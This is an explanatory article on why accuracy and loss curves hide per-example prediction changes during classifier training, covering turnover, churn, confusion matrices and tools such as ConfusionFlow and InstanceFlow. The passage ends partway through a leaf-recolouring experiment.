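# What accuracy and loss curves hide about how classifiers learn, and what following individual predictions shows

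## What do accuracy and loss curves measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter has two classes, while an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten, including cat, dog and truck. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts those weights until the network's answers agree with the correct labels.

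People who train a classifier usually track its progress by plotting its accuracy or average loss over a whole dataset, once per round of training. Each point summarizes thousands of predictions, so some predictions can change from one point to the next without changing the curve. Researchers have been trying to establish how many predictions change this way, why, and whether it matters.

### How a classifier learns

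For each input, a neural network first computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. If the scores for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is cat, the class with the largest probability. Probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 would give the same label, but a slight change in the weights could then change it to dog.

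An item of data together with its correct label is an instance, or example. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Gradient descent then moves all the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

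$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The network uses the same weights for every image, so a step computed from one batch can also change its outputs on images outside that batch.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. TensorFlow's *TensorBoard Scalars*, a tutorial for a popular program that charts training, uses a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in batches of 500. With 60,000 training digits, each epoch has 120 updates. The developer can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* suggests saving one at the end of every epoch and going back to the best one afterwards.

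"Best" has to mean best on data outside the training set, because a large enough network can memorise its training examples. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, check progress on the validation set, and use the test set only once, for a final measurement. They need the test set because each time they keep a setting because it did well on the validation set, a little information about that set leaks into the model. After many such choices, the validation score overstates how well the model performs on new data.

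### Accuracy and loss

Accuracy is the share of examples whose predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ matches the true label $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise. A spam filter that labels three of four messages correctly has an accuracy of 0.75.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities as well as the label. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give it for one example as $-\sum_c y_c \log(p_c)$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss of a dataset is the mean over its examples:

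$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(\text{true class})$$

The documentation for *log_loss* in the Python library scikit-learn gives an example in which a filter classifies four messages. The filter assigns the correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65. The losses are 0.105, 0.105, 0.223 and 0.431, with a mean of 0.216, and the accuracy is 100%. If the last probability dropped to 0.45, the filter would mislabel that message, accuracy would fall to 75%, and the mean loss would rise to 0.308.

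Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. Hugging Face's *Understanding Learning Curves*, part of a free online course, illustrates this with a classifier that separates cats from dogs. The classifier gives a dog picture a probability of 0.3 of being a dog, and one step later 0.4. The loss on that picture falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer is still wrong. Accuracy rises only when the probability passes 0.5. This is why loss curves tend to be smooth and accuracy curves move in steps.

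Loss also has no upper limit. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.01, its loss on that example is 4.6, about the same as its total loss on 44 examples where it gives the right class a probability of 0.9. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise the average loss while accuracy stays the same or improves.

A global curve plots accuracy or loss, computed for the whole dataset, over the course of training. The log from the TensorFlow tutorial contains the numbers for such a curve, and its validation figures come from 10,000 digits outside the training set.

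| Epoch | Training loss | Training accuracy | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4379 | 87.88% | 0.2041 | 94.30% |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 94.71% | 0.1462 | 95.91% |
| 3 | 0.1355 | 96.13% | 0.1170 | 96.70% |
| 4 | 0.1058 | 96.94% | 0.0954 | 97.23% |
| 5 | 0.0872 | 97.52% | 0.0843 | 97.49% |

Between the fourth and fifth epochs, the number of validation digits classified correctly rose from 9,723 to 9,749, a net gain of 26. The log does not record which digits switched between right and wrong.

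### What global curves are good for

A global curve is the right tool for several everyday decisions, the most common of which is when to stop training. At first, training and validation loss fall together. Later, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises. This is a sign of overfitting, which means the network is learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new data. Early stopping ends the run at about that point. In the Hugging Face course, training stops once the validation loss has not improved for three checks in a row, and the program reloads the best checkpoint.

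Global curves also help reveal runs that have gone wrong. In *Deep Learning with Python*, an MNIST network's accuracy gets stuck somewhere between 20% and 40% because the learning rate of 1 is far too high. The same network trains when the rate is 0.01. The curves can also be used to compare how fast different models or settings learn, but small gaps call for caution because even runs with the same settings can differ. The TensorFlow tutorial trains its digit network twice without changing the settings, and the runs end at 97.49% and 97.54% accuracy.

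Language models perhaps best show why the average is useful. They are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is classification with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Their average loss falls along a predictable curve as the model, the data or the training time grows. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write this curve as $L(a) = k a^{-\alpha} + E$, where $a$ is the quantity that grows and $k$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are fitted constants. Developers use such scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing budget between a larger model and more data, and the loss on one token would be a poor basis for that decision.

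Stopping training at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between two kinds of error. Berta and colleagues split the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, as when it is 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time, and a developer can remove it after training by rescaling the probabilities. Refinement error is the rest of the loss, and it reflects how well the network can tell the classes apart. When the researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch that was best for neither. A loss curve can therefore hide one error rising while the other falls. The researchers propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and correcting the calibration afterwards, which gave a lower test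 loss across several kinds of model and data.

### The confusion matrix

Each of a classifier's errors also has a direction, from the true class to the predicted one. The confusion matrix records this. In scikit-learn's *confusion_matrix*, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of examples of true class $i$ that the classifier labelled as class $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is the diagonal total divided by the number of examples.

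The matrix below comes from scikit-learn's *Evaluate the performance of a classifier with Confusion Matrix*, where a deliberately poorly tuned classifier sorts 38 iris flowers into three species.

| True species | Labelled setosa | Labelled versicolor | Labelled virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Versicolor | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Virginica | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The diagonal adds up to 32, so the accuracy is 84%. All six errors are in one cell: the classifier recognises every setosa and every virginica but mislabels six of the sixteen versicolor flowers as virginica. The accuracy would also be 84% if the six errors were spread across all three species, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

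Accuracy is even more misleading when class sizes are unequal. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a dataset in which 90% of the items belong to class A. A program that always answers "A" reaches 90% accuracy without learning anything. Its confusion matrix would show that it labeled every class B item as A.

### Three levels of detail

*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tool for charting confusion matrices over time, distinguishes three levels of detail for assessing a classifier's performance. At the global level, a single score, such as accuracy, covers the entire dataset. The class level includes separate scores for each class and the confusion matrix. The instance level shows each item's true label alongside its predicted label or predicted probabilities.

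All three use the same predictions, aggregated to different degrees. For the digit network above, a full record of the predicted validation labels over five epochs would have 50,000 entries, one per digit per epoch. Five confusion matrices reduce them to 500 counts, and the accuracy curve reduces them to five numbers. You can compute the matrices from the full record and the accuracies from the matrices, but you can't recover the matrices from the accuracies or the full record from the matrices. Two successive epochs can even have identical confusion matrices when the predictions for some digits have changed.

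Loss is also an average over individual examples. Wang and colleagues looked at each token's loss separately and found that it tends to stay on a plateau, drop abruptly and settle on another, at different times for different tokens. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to save computation in training by no longer computing updates from an example once its loss is stable enough.

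### The claim about monitoring tools

Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit introduced a tool for following single examples through training in *InstanceFlow* (2020). They wrote that software for analysing performance over time is "typically limited to global, single-value performance measures". If they were right, developers were watching training at the coarsest of the three levels and largely missing what happened at the other two.

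The reference they cite for that sentence does little to support it, because it compares performance measures, not tools, and dates from 2009. The ConfusionFlow paper, which shares two of its authors with InstanceFlow, gives better evidence in a survey of seventeen published systems. Ten of them offered some view of training over time, and about half of those ten showed class-level information, even counting partial support. Two, Blocks and ML-o-scope, had a confusion matrix with a slider for choosing the epoch, so users saw one epoch at a time and had to remember the previous one. A few systems showed single instances, again mostly for one epoch at a time. "Typically" was therefore a fair word in 2020, though the people making the claim were building tools to fill the gap, and their survey covered mainly research software.

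The claim no longer describes what tools can do. Weights & Biases, whose software many developers use to log training runs, explains in *Visualize tables* how to store a model's predictions on individual examples at each epoch and compare two epochs side by side, matched by example. Its illustration uses MNIST digits over five epochs. But a developer has to choose to log such a table, and the introductory material from Hugging Face and TensorFlow still teaches beginners to watch loss and accuracy.

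## How can a curve stay flat while individual predictions change?

Between the fourth and fifth epochs of TensorFlow's digit example, the number of correct validation predictions rose by 26. The network may have corrected 26 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 226 and made 200 new ones. Either way, the accuracy curve passes through the same two points. Simple arithmetic gives the exact relation between the curve and these changes, and a limit on how much change the curve can hide.

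### Gains minus losses

Run two checkpoints of a model on the same examples and mark every answer right or wrong. Each example then belongs to one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1:

| | Right at the later checkpoint | Wrong at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the earlier checkpoint | $r$ (right twice) | $l$ (lost) |
| Wrong at the earlier checkpoint | $g$ (gained) | $u$ (wrong twice) |

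The earlier accuracy $a$ is the sum of the first row, $r + l$. The later accuracy $b$ is the sum of the first column, $r + g$. Subtracting one from the other removes $r$ and leaves

$$b = a + g - l$$

Later accuracy equals earlier accuracy plus the gained share (examples that went from wrong to right) minus the lost share (examples that went from right to wrong). The curve is flat whenever the two shares are equal, whether both are zero or both are 20%. *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) gives the same equation for image classifiers, with the end of training as the later checkpoint, and calls the share lost by then the forget fraction.

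The equation holds for any two sets of answers to the same questions, even without training in between. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, took a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures and shuffled the order in which it received the pieces of each picture. The model scored 78.1% on 64 questions with and without the shuffle, but two answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The researchers then tried three shuffles on a set of 192 questions. On average, a shuffle changed nine answers and lowered the number of correct answers by a third of an answer.

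Turnover adds the gained and lost shares instead of subtracting one from the other. Let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is right at the earlier checkpoint and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i'$ be the same for the later one. Then

$$b - a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i' - c_i), \qquad g + l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i' - c_i|$$

A lost example contributes −1 to the first sum and +1 to the second, so losses can cancel gains only in the first. Turnover can still miss changes between the two checkpoints. If an image goes from right to wrong and back between epochs 10 and 20, it counts as unchanged in a comparison of those two epochs. Adding up the turnover between each pair of neighbouring epochs gives a total that is at least as large, and usually larger.

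### The limits on turnover

Two accuracies, $a$ and $b$, set limits on the turnover but do not determine it exactly. The turnover must be at least $|a-b|$, because it takes at least that many switches to move the accuracy from one value to the other. It equals $|a-b|$ only if all the switches go in the same direction.

There are two upper limits. Adding the accuracies gives $a + b = 2r + g + l$, so turnover is $a + b - 2r$ and cannot exceed $a + b$. Adding the error rates gives $(1-a) + (1-b) = g + l + 2u$, so it cannot exceed $2 - a - b$ either. Together:

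$$|a-b| \;\le\; g + l \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

Only the second upper limit matters for most trained classifiers. The turnover can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every gained example was an error before and every lost example is an error now.

For accuracies of 90% and 91%, the formula shows that between 1% and 19% of the examples change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) used this case to explain why replacing one model with a slightly better one can be disruptive. At best, the new model keeps all of the old model's right answers and corrects its errors on 1% of the examples. At worst, it corrects all of the old model's errors, 10% of the examples, and makes new errors on another 9%.

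| Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | Lowest possible turnover | Highest possible turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 91% | 1% | 19% |
| 97.23% | 97.49% | 0.26% | 5.28% |

At 50% accuracy, every answer could switch between right and wrong without changing the accuracy curve. The range of possible switches narrows as accuracy approaches 100%, so few can go unnoticed in the curve of a nearly perfect classifier. The last row shows the digit network, whose answers switched on between 26 and 528 of the 10,000 validation digits.

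A small net gain is stronger evidence of improvement when turnover is at the low end of that range. If only 26 digits switched and all of them were gains, luck is a very unlikely explanation. If 528 switched, there were 277 gains and 251 losses. Had a coin toss decided whether each switch was a gain or a loss, the difference between the two totals would have had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{528}$, or about 23, so a difference of 26 would be unremarkable. Cormier and colleagues make the same point about checking whether a new model is better. With 1% turnover, ten labelled examples on which the two models disagree are enough to show that it is, but with 19%, it takes almost 1,000.

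### One hundred images, 29 changed labels

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly at one epoch and 80 at a later one. Between the two epochs, it goes from right to wrong on 12 images and from wrong to right on 12 others. It is right both times on 68 images and wrong both times on 8. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 24% of the images switched between right and wrong.

Even turnover leaves something out. Of the 8 images that are wrong twice, 5 move from one wrong class to another, such as a dog that the classifier first labels as a cat and then as a truck. Prediction churn includes these moves. It is the share of examples whose predicted label changes, and Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write it in a form equivalent to

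$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i' \neq \hat{y}_i]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i'$ are the earlier and later predicted labels. In the example, the churn is 12 + 12 + 5 = 29%.

The table below shows every move between labels. Each row covers the images of one true class that shared a label at the earlier epoch, split by their label at the later epoch.

| True class | Earlier label | Later label: cat | Later label: dog | Later label: truck | Total |
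|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 27 | 4 | 1 | 32 |
| Cat | Dog | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cat | Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | Cat | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Dog | Dog | 4 | 27 | 1 | 32 |
| Dog | Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Truck | Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Truck | Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | Truck | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |

In the five wrong-to-wrong moves, two cats swap the predicted labels dog and truck, two dogs swap cat and truck, and one truck changes from cat to dog. These moves cannot change accuracy because its formula counts every wrong label as 0.

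A confusion matrix distinguishes one wrong label from another, but in this example it also stays the same. At the earlier epoch, the classifier labels 32 cats as cats, 6 as dogs and 2 as trucks. At the later epoch, the counts are again 32, 6 and 2 (the column totals of the first three rows). All nine entries of the matrix are the same at both epochs, although 29 labels have changed. The example is deliberately extreme, and in practice some entries would usually shift. But opposite moves within a true class cancel in a confusion matrix, just as gains and losses cancel in the accuracy.

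With only two classes, as in the yes-or-no questions of Qiao and colleagues and the two-class models of Cormier and colleagues, a wrong prediction can only change to the correct label, so churn equals turnover. With more classes, churn can be larger than turnover because a prediction can also change from one wrong label to another, but the same cap applies. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn never exceeds the sum of the two error rates, which is 40% in the example. Two different labels cannot both be correct, so every changed label involves at least one error.

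### Cancellation in the loss

The average loss reflects a network's confidence, which accuracy does not, but it can also stay flat when rises in some images' losses cancel falls in others. For example, one of 40 images might have a loss of 0.1 at the earlier epoch, while the other 39 each have a loss of 0.3. If the first image's loss rises to 4.0 by the later epoch and each of the others falls to 0.2, the rise of 3.9 equals the 39 falls of 0.1, so the average is 0.295 both times.

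The network's probability for the first image's correct class falls from about 0.90 to 0.02, so its prediction is now confidently wrong. For the other 39 images, the probability of the correct class rises from 0.74 to 0.82, and none of the predicted labels change. The average *absolute* change in loss is 0.195, about two thirds of the average loss.

Here the accuracy curve would reveal the problem, because accuracy on the 40 images falls from 100% to 97.5%. Watching both curves is therefore better than watching one, but together they can still miss changes. Suppose two cat pictures exchange their predicted probabilities, so that the network now gets the first wrong and the second right. Accuracy, average loss and the confusion matrix all stay the same, because none of them depends on which cat picture received which prediction.

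### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a deep network. They usually averaged the scores of many people or animals at each stage of practice and drew one learning curve for the group. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces doubts about this averaging to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that behaviour can be understood only by studying individuals. In 1956 William Estes stated the objection mathematically. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) summarises his argument that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve.

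Smith and Ell illustrate this with 50 simulated learners, each of whom jumps from guessing to near-perfect answers at a different moment. The average rises gradually, although no learner improves gradually. Every lasting change is an improvement, so gains and losses don't cancel out, but the average still hides when each change happens and how abrupt it is. The same can happen with a classifier, and Wang and colleagues found such staggered drops in the losses of single tokens. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern across families of puzzles. One model improved on 164 families, got worse on one and never solved any puzzle from another 11. On some families, it went abruptly from failure to high accuracy, so the average curve did not describe progress on a typical family.

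Averaging preserves the shape of some curves. Estes worked out which ones, and the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* gives his rule. A curve keeps its form if each of its parameters stands alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on the amount of practice. The average of straight lines is a straight line, and the average of curves of the form $a + bx + cx^2$ has that form too. The average of exponential curves $a + be^{-cx}$ generally does not, because $c$ is in the exponent. In *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) found that group data give trustworthy estimates for a common family of memory and judgement models under fairly general conditions.

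A gradual average can hide sudden learning, but individuals may also learn gradually. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the gradual learning curves of conditioned animals were largely a product of averaging, and that individual animals often changed abruptly. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, agreed that only individual records could settle the question, and fitted a curve that could be a sudden step or a slow climb to each of 22 rats learning to expect food after a signal. Many rats took a while to begin responding, but after that their responses increased fairly gradually. One typical rat needed 75 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. People who have to discover a rule for sorting pictures seem to learn more suddenly. When Smith and Ell lined up individual records at the point where each person mastered the task, accuracy jumped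 by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

### How much change the curves hide in practice

For classifiers, too, the arithmetic shows only what is possible. If accuracy is 80% at two epochs, turnover between them could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and measuring it requires comparing the individual predictions.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared separate training runs by training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 five times, with different random starting weights and a different order of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 91.66%, and churn between runs averaged 7.96%, almost half the maximum of roughly 16.7% that the error rates allow. When they kept the starting weights and image order the same, churn was zero on ordinary processors, where the calculations were exactly repeatable, and 3.7% on graphics processors, where they were not. Average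 accuracy was about 91.75% in both cases, close to that of the first runs despite the large differences in churn.

Developers often compress a language model by storing its weights with less precision, then cite a nearly unchanged test score as evidence that little was lost. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that many answers can switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right while the score stays about the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured this across 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its baseline on a particular task. The median turnover, which Singh calls "churn", was about five times the median difference in accuracy.

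In a separate experiment, Singh compressed one language model with two different methods and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. However, 9.12% of the answers were right only with the first method and 8.54% only with the second, so the turnover, which is the total of the two, was 17.66%. Singh chose this case because it is easy to read. Its ratio of turnover to accuracy gap, about 30 to 1, was the highest among the eight cases in the experiment, where the median was 12.7 to 1.

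The most direct evidence on flat curves comes from the 145 comparisons in Singh's larger collection where the two models had the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the models still differed in which questions they got right. In the other 17, they got the same questions right, so equal accuracy sometimes means that no correct answers were gained or lost.

These measurements compare finished models, and two checkpoints of a single run might differ less because the later one starts from the earlier one's weights. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracks a language model's scores on individual test questions across checkpoints of one run. The scores fluctuated. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints or pooling their predictions reduced the fluctuations, so at least some of the movement was temporary.

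## What do tools that follow classes and single images through training show?

Turnover and churn each give a single number for how many predictions change across the whole dataset. They don't show which classes or images the changes affect, or the direction of the changes. Since about 2019, several research groups have built visual tools that show these details. The early tools followed small image classifiers, and tools from 2026 have extended the approach to hundreds of classes and to language models.

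### Confusion over time

ConfusionFlow, a tool by Hinterreiter and colleagues, replaces the number in each cell of the confusion matrix with a small plot of that number over training. For example, the cell in the row "auto" and the column "truck" shows how many cars the network labelled as trucks after each epoch. Each plot is either a line or a strip of colour whose brightness shows the count. The diagonal holds the class names instead of the counts of correct predictions, which are so much higher that they would make the errors hard to see. An extra column shows how many images of each class the network missed, and an extra row shows how many images it wrongly assigned to each class. The tool requires only the predicted and true labels from each epoch, so it works with any kind of classifier.

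Each cell can show several sets of results, each in its own strip. Hinterreiter and colleagues used this to compare a network's errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with its errors on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and smaller test set with the same ten classes. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but an accuracy curve would not have shown which classes the network confused more often. Although most cells looked alike for the two sets, the network confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the new images throughout training.

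The main case is choosing which handwritten digits a person should label next when labelling is expensive. The classifier trains again after each new label, so the plots run over labels instead of epochs. A strategy called Smallest Margin picks the digit the classifier is least certain about. Dense Areas First imitates people, who tend to pick typical digits from crowded regions of the data. With 50 labels, Smallest Margin reached almost 60% accuracy and Dense Areas First almost 55%, and their accuracy curves looked similar. But the confusion of 9 with 4 developed very differently under the two strategies. Under Smallest Margin, the classifier also confused 8 with almost every other digit, until its confusion of 0 and 8 dropped at around the 35th label.

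The researchers took the contrast as support for their view that the strategies have complementary strengths. They may be right, but a single label can change a lot when there are only 50. A Greedy strategy, which used the true labels to pick the most useful digits and served as an upper limit, suddenly lost accuracy at the eleventh label, when confusion among 0, 4 and 9 rose. The researchers left it to repeated experiments to establish whether those particular digits had anything to do with the drop. The difference over 9 and 4 also needs to be checked with repeated experiments.

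Class-level plots can also reveal errors that appear late in training. Hinterreiter and colleagues trained a simple network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, and looked closely at ten kinds of vehicle. The network was generally good at telling rockets from other vehicles, but when training went on too long, it began to label some tractors and buses as rockets. A developer who looked only at the final confusion matrix, which has 10,000 cells, could easily miss these few errors or fail to notice that they were new. The long training hurt performance on tractors most, probably because the network increasingly confused them with trains and tanks. Test performance on trees did not fall behind training performance as it did for the other groups, apparently because the network could barely tell kinds of tree apart even on the training images.

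In the most dramatic case, a six-layer network learned to sort Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of fashion items in ten classes, but its accuracy fell to about 30% after ten epochs. The researchers also trained a copy of the network, deleting 20% of its remaining connections at every epoch, and its accuracy collapsed slightly later. After 15 epochs, fewer than 4% of the connections were left. The researchers reset these to their starting weights and trained the thinned network again, and its accuracy stayed high.

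In both networks that collapsed, confusion among sneakers, sandals and ankle boots rose considerably. The original network also labelled many other items as trousers or coats at two of the later epochs. The collapse affected two clothing pairs less, shirts with T-shirts and pullovers with shirts, and Hinterreiter and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% accuracy to them. The cells for those pairs are weak evidence for this, because if a failing network labels most shirts as coats, it will mistake fewer of them for T-shirts without recognising any more shirts. The column of missed images is a better guide because it counts every shirt the network got wrong, whatever label it received.

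ConfusionFlow works well up to about 15 classes and becomes hard to read at about 20, because doubling the number of classes cuts the space for each cell to a quarter. When the researchers searched the public repository OpenML in 2020, 368 of its 434 datasets with more than two classes had fewer than 15. But well-known image collections have 100 or even 1,000 classes.

### Following every image

In a confusion matrix, images that enter a cell offset images that leave it, so a cell in ConfusionFlow can keep the same brightness while the images in it change. Pühringer and colleagues built InstanceFlow to show which images move.

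Its main display is a flow diagram. Epochs run from left to right. Each class the user selects has its own horizontal lane, and the remaining classes share a lane called "Other". Bands connect the lanes from one epoch to the next, and a band's width shows how many images moved from one predicted class to another. If 12 tractors leave the rocket lane and 12 others enter it, the bands show both movements.

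The user can then switch on a small rectangle for every image. Its colour shows the true class, and its shape shows whether the image has just arrived in the lane, is about to leave it, both, or neither. Clicking on a rectangle or a band draws a trace, a line that follows an image through all the epochs. The line has one colour where the image moves to the correct class and another where it moves to a wrong one.

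Interesting images are hard to find in a diagram with thousands of them, so InstanceFlow also has a table with a row for each image. Each row contains the picture, its true class, a coloured strip showing the predicted label at each epoch, and three scores. Users can sort and filter by any of these columns, and selecting an image in the table highlights it in the diagram. By default, the table leaves out images that the network classified correctly at every epoch.

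### Three scores for an image's history

Let $C(i)$ be the true class of image $i$ and $P(i,j)$ its predicted class at epoch $j$, for $k$ epochs and $n$ possible classes. The misclassification score is the share of epochs at which the prediction was wrong:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[P(i,j) \neq C(i)]$$

Variability is the number of different classes that the network predicted for the image, divided by the number of possible classes:

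$$V(i) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{P(i,1), \dots, P(i,k)\}\bigr|$$

Frequency is the share of steps between neighbouring epochs at which the predicted class changed:

$$F(i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \mathbf{1}[P(i,j) \neq P(i,j+1)]$$

Frequency includes moves from one wrong class to another, unlike a count of forgetting events, which are only the changes from right to wrong.

Suppose a classifier has three possible classes, auto (A), truck (T) and a third that it never predicts here. It labels three pictures of cars over five epochs:

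| Predicted labels | Misclassification score | Variability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAATT | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| ATATA | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 4/4 = 1 |
| TTAAA | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

All three cars have the same misclassification score and the same variability. Frequency is higher for ATATA, whose label changes at every step. But all three scores are the same for AAATT, which the network stopped classifying correctly, and TTAAA, which it learned, although a developer would want to treat these two cars very differently. The scores count wrong epochs, classes and changes without regard to their order.

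Averaging the scores over all images gives the averages of the global curves. The average misclassification score equals the average error rate over the epochs, which is 40% for these three cars. The average frequency equals the average churn between neighbouring epochs, which is 0.5 here because one or two of the three labels change at each step. The scores therefore show how much each image contributes to the error and churn, but each score still summarizes a longer record.

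InstanceFlow does keep that record. The coloured strips in its table show AAATT and TTAAA as mirror images, and users can filter the strips by pattern, for example to find every image with a run of A followed by a run of T. The scores are most useful for narrowing thousands of images to a few dozen whose full histories someone can then read.

### The antique cars

Pühringer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a simple network trained on CIFAR-10. Its developer is content with the overall performance but notices that the network confuses cars and trucks. Grouping the table by true class confirms the problem, since the network predicts "truck" for cars almost as often as "auto". The developer then hides the other classes and sorts the images by high misclassification score and low variability, which brings up images that the network keeps giving the same wrong label. Most of them are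 cars that it mistakes for trucks, and the cars at the top of the list are all old and bulky.

The traces then showed that the network had labelled the selected antique cars correctly in the early epochs. Its predictions for them later switched to "truck", one car after another, and mostly stayed there. The scores could not have revealed this. The developer also traced some randomly chosen modern-looking cars, and many had the opposite history, with a wrong label at first and a stable, correct one afterwards. In the notation used for the three cars above, the antique cars resemble AAATT and these modern ones TTAAA.

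Pühringer and colleagues suggest that the network gradually learned features that favour modern cars over antique ones. This is plausible, since a feature that helps to recognise trucks may also fit a tall, boxy car, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it. The developer in the story is an imagined user, the network is small, and the case covers several cars from one training run, picked out by eye. One could test the hypothesis by sorting all the cars into antique and modern without looking at the predictions, then comparing how often the network stops labelling each kind correctly over several runs. The developer could also add more antique cars to the training set, as the paper suggests, and check whether the network then keeps labelling other antique cars correctly.

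The case shows only that, in at least one run, predictions for a recognisable kind of image went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, and that a user could find this with a few clicks. The display would be harder to use on a larger problem. It gets cluttered with more than about 100 selected images, and with 15 or more classes there are too many possible paths to follow without grouping them. Unlike ConfusionFlow, it also has no good way to compare two models.

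### From a suspicion to a test

A more recent tool for class-level errors comes closer to testing its explanations. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) draws the confusion matrix as a web of dots, one for each class, with arrows from the true class to the predicted one. A thicker arrow means the network makes that error more often. An algorithm then finds groups of classes with many errors among them. The paper applies this method, called GRAPHIC, to CIFAR-100 and to a collection with 200 classes, well beyond the range of ConfusionFlow. To look inside the network, GRAPHIC trains a simple classifier to reproduce the network's predictions from the values computed at a chosen layer. This gives a confusion matrix for each layer as well as each epoch, but takes several extra hours of computing.

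After one epoch on CIFAR-100, the researchers' network classified only 3.14% of images correctly and gave a few labels far too often, mainly computer keyboard, sea and possum. When they kept the starting weights but changed the order of the training images, road and bear replaced sea and possum, while keyboard remained. So the labels a network overuses at the start of training depend partly on which images it happens to process first.

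This matters for the antique cars because an early correct label can be luck. If a network labels nearly every vehicle "auto" for a few epochs, it will be right about antique cars without having learned anything about them, and wrong once it starts using the label "truck". Many of the modern cars had a wrong label at first, which is some evidence against this explanation, but repeating the run with a different image order would be a better check.

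By the end of training, accuracy reached 70.26%, and most errors were confusions between classes in the same group, such as trees, animals or people. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the network often labelled maples as oaks. Maples in the dataset often have red or yellow autumn leaves and oaks are mostly green, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on leaf colour. To test this, they recoloured the leaves in five pictures of each tree by hand.

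- Three maples went from autumn colours to green. The network then labelled two of them as oaks and one as a willow.
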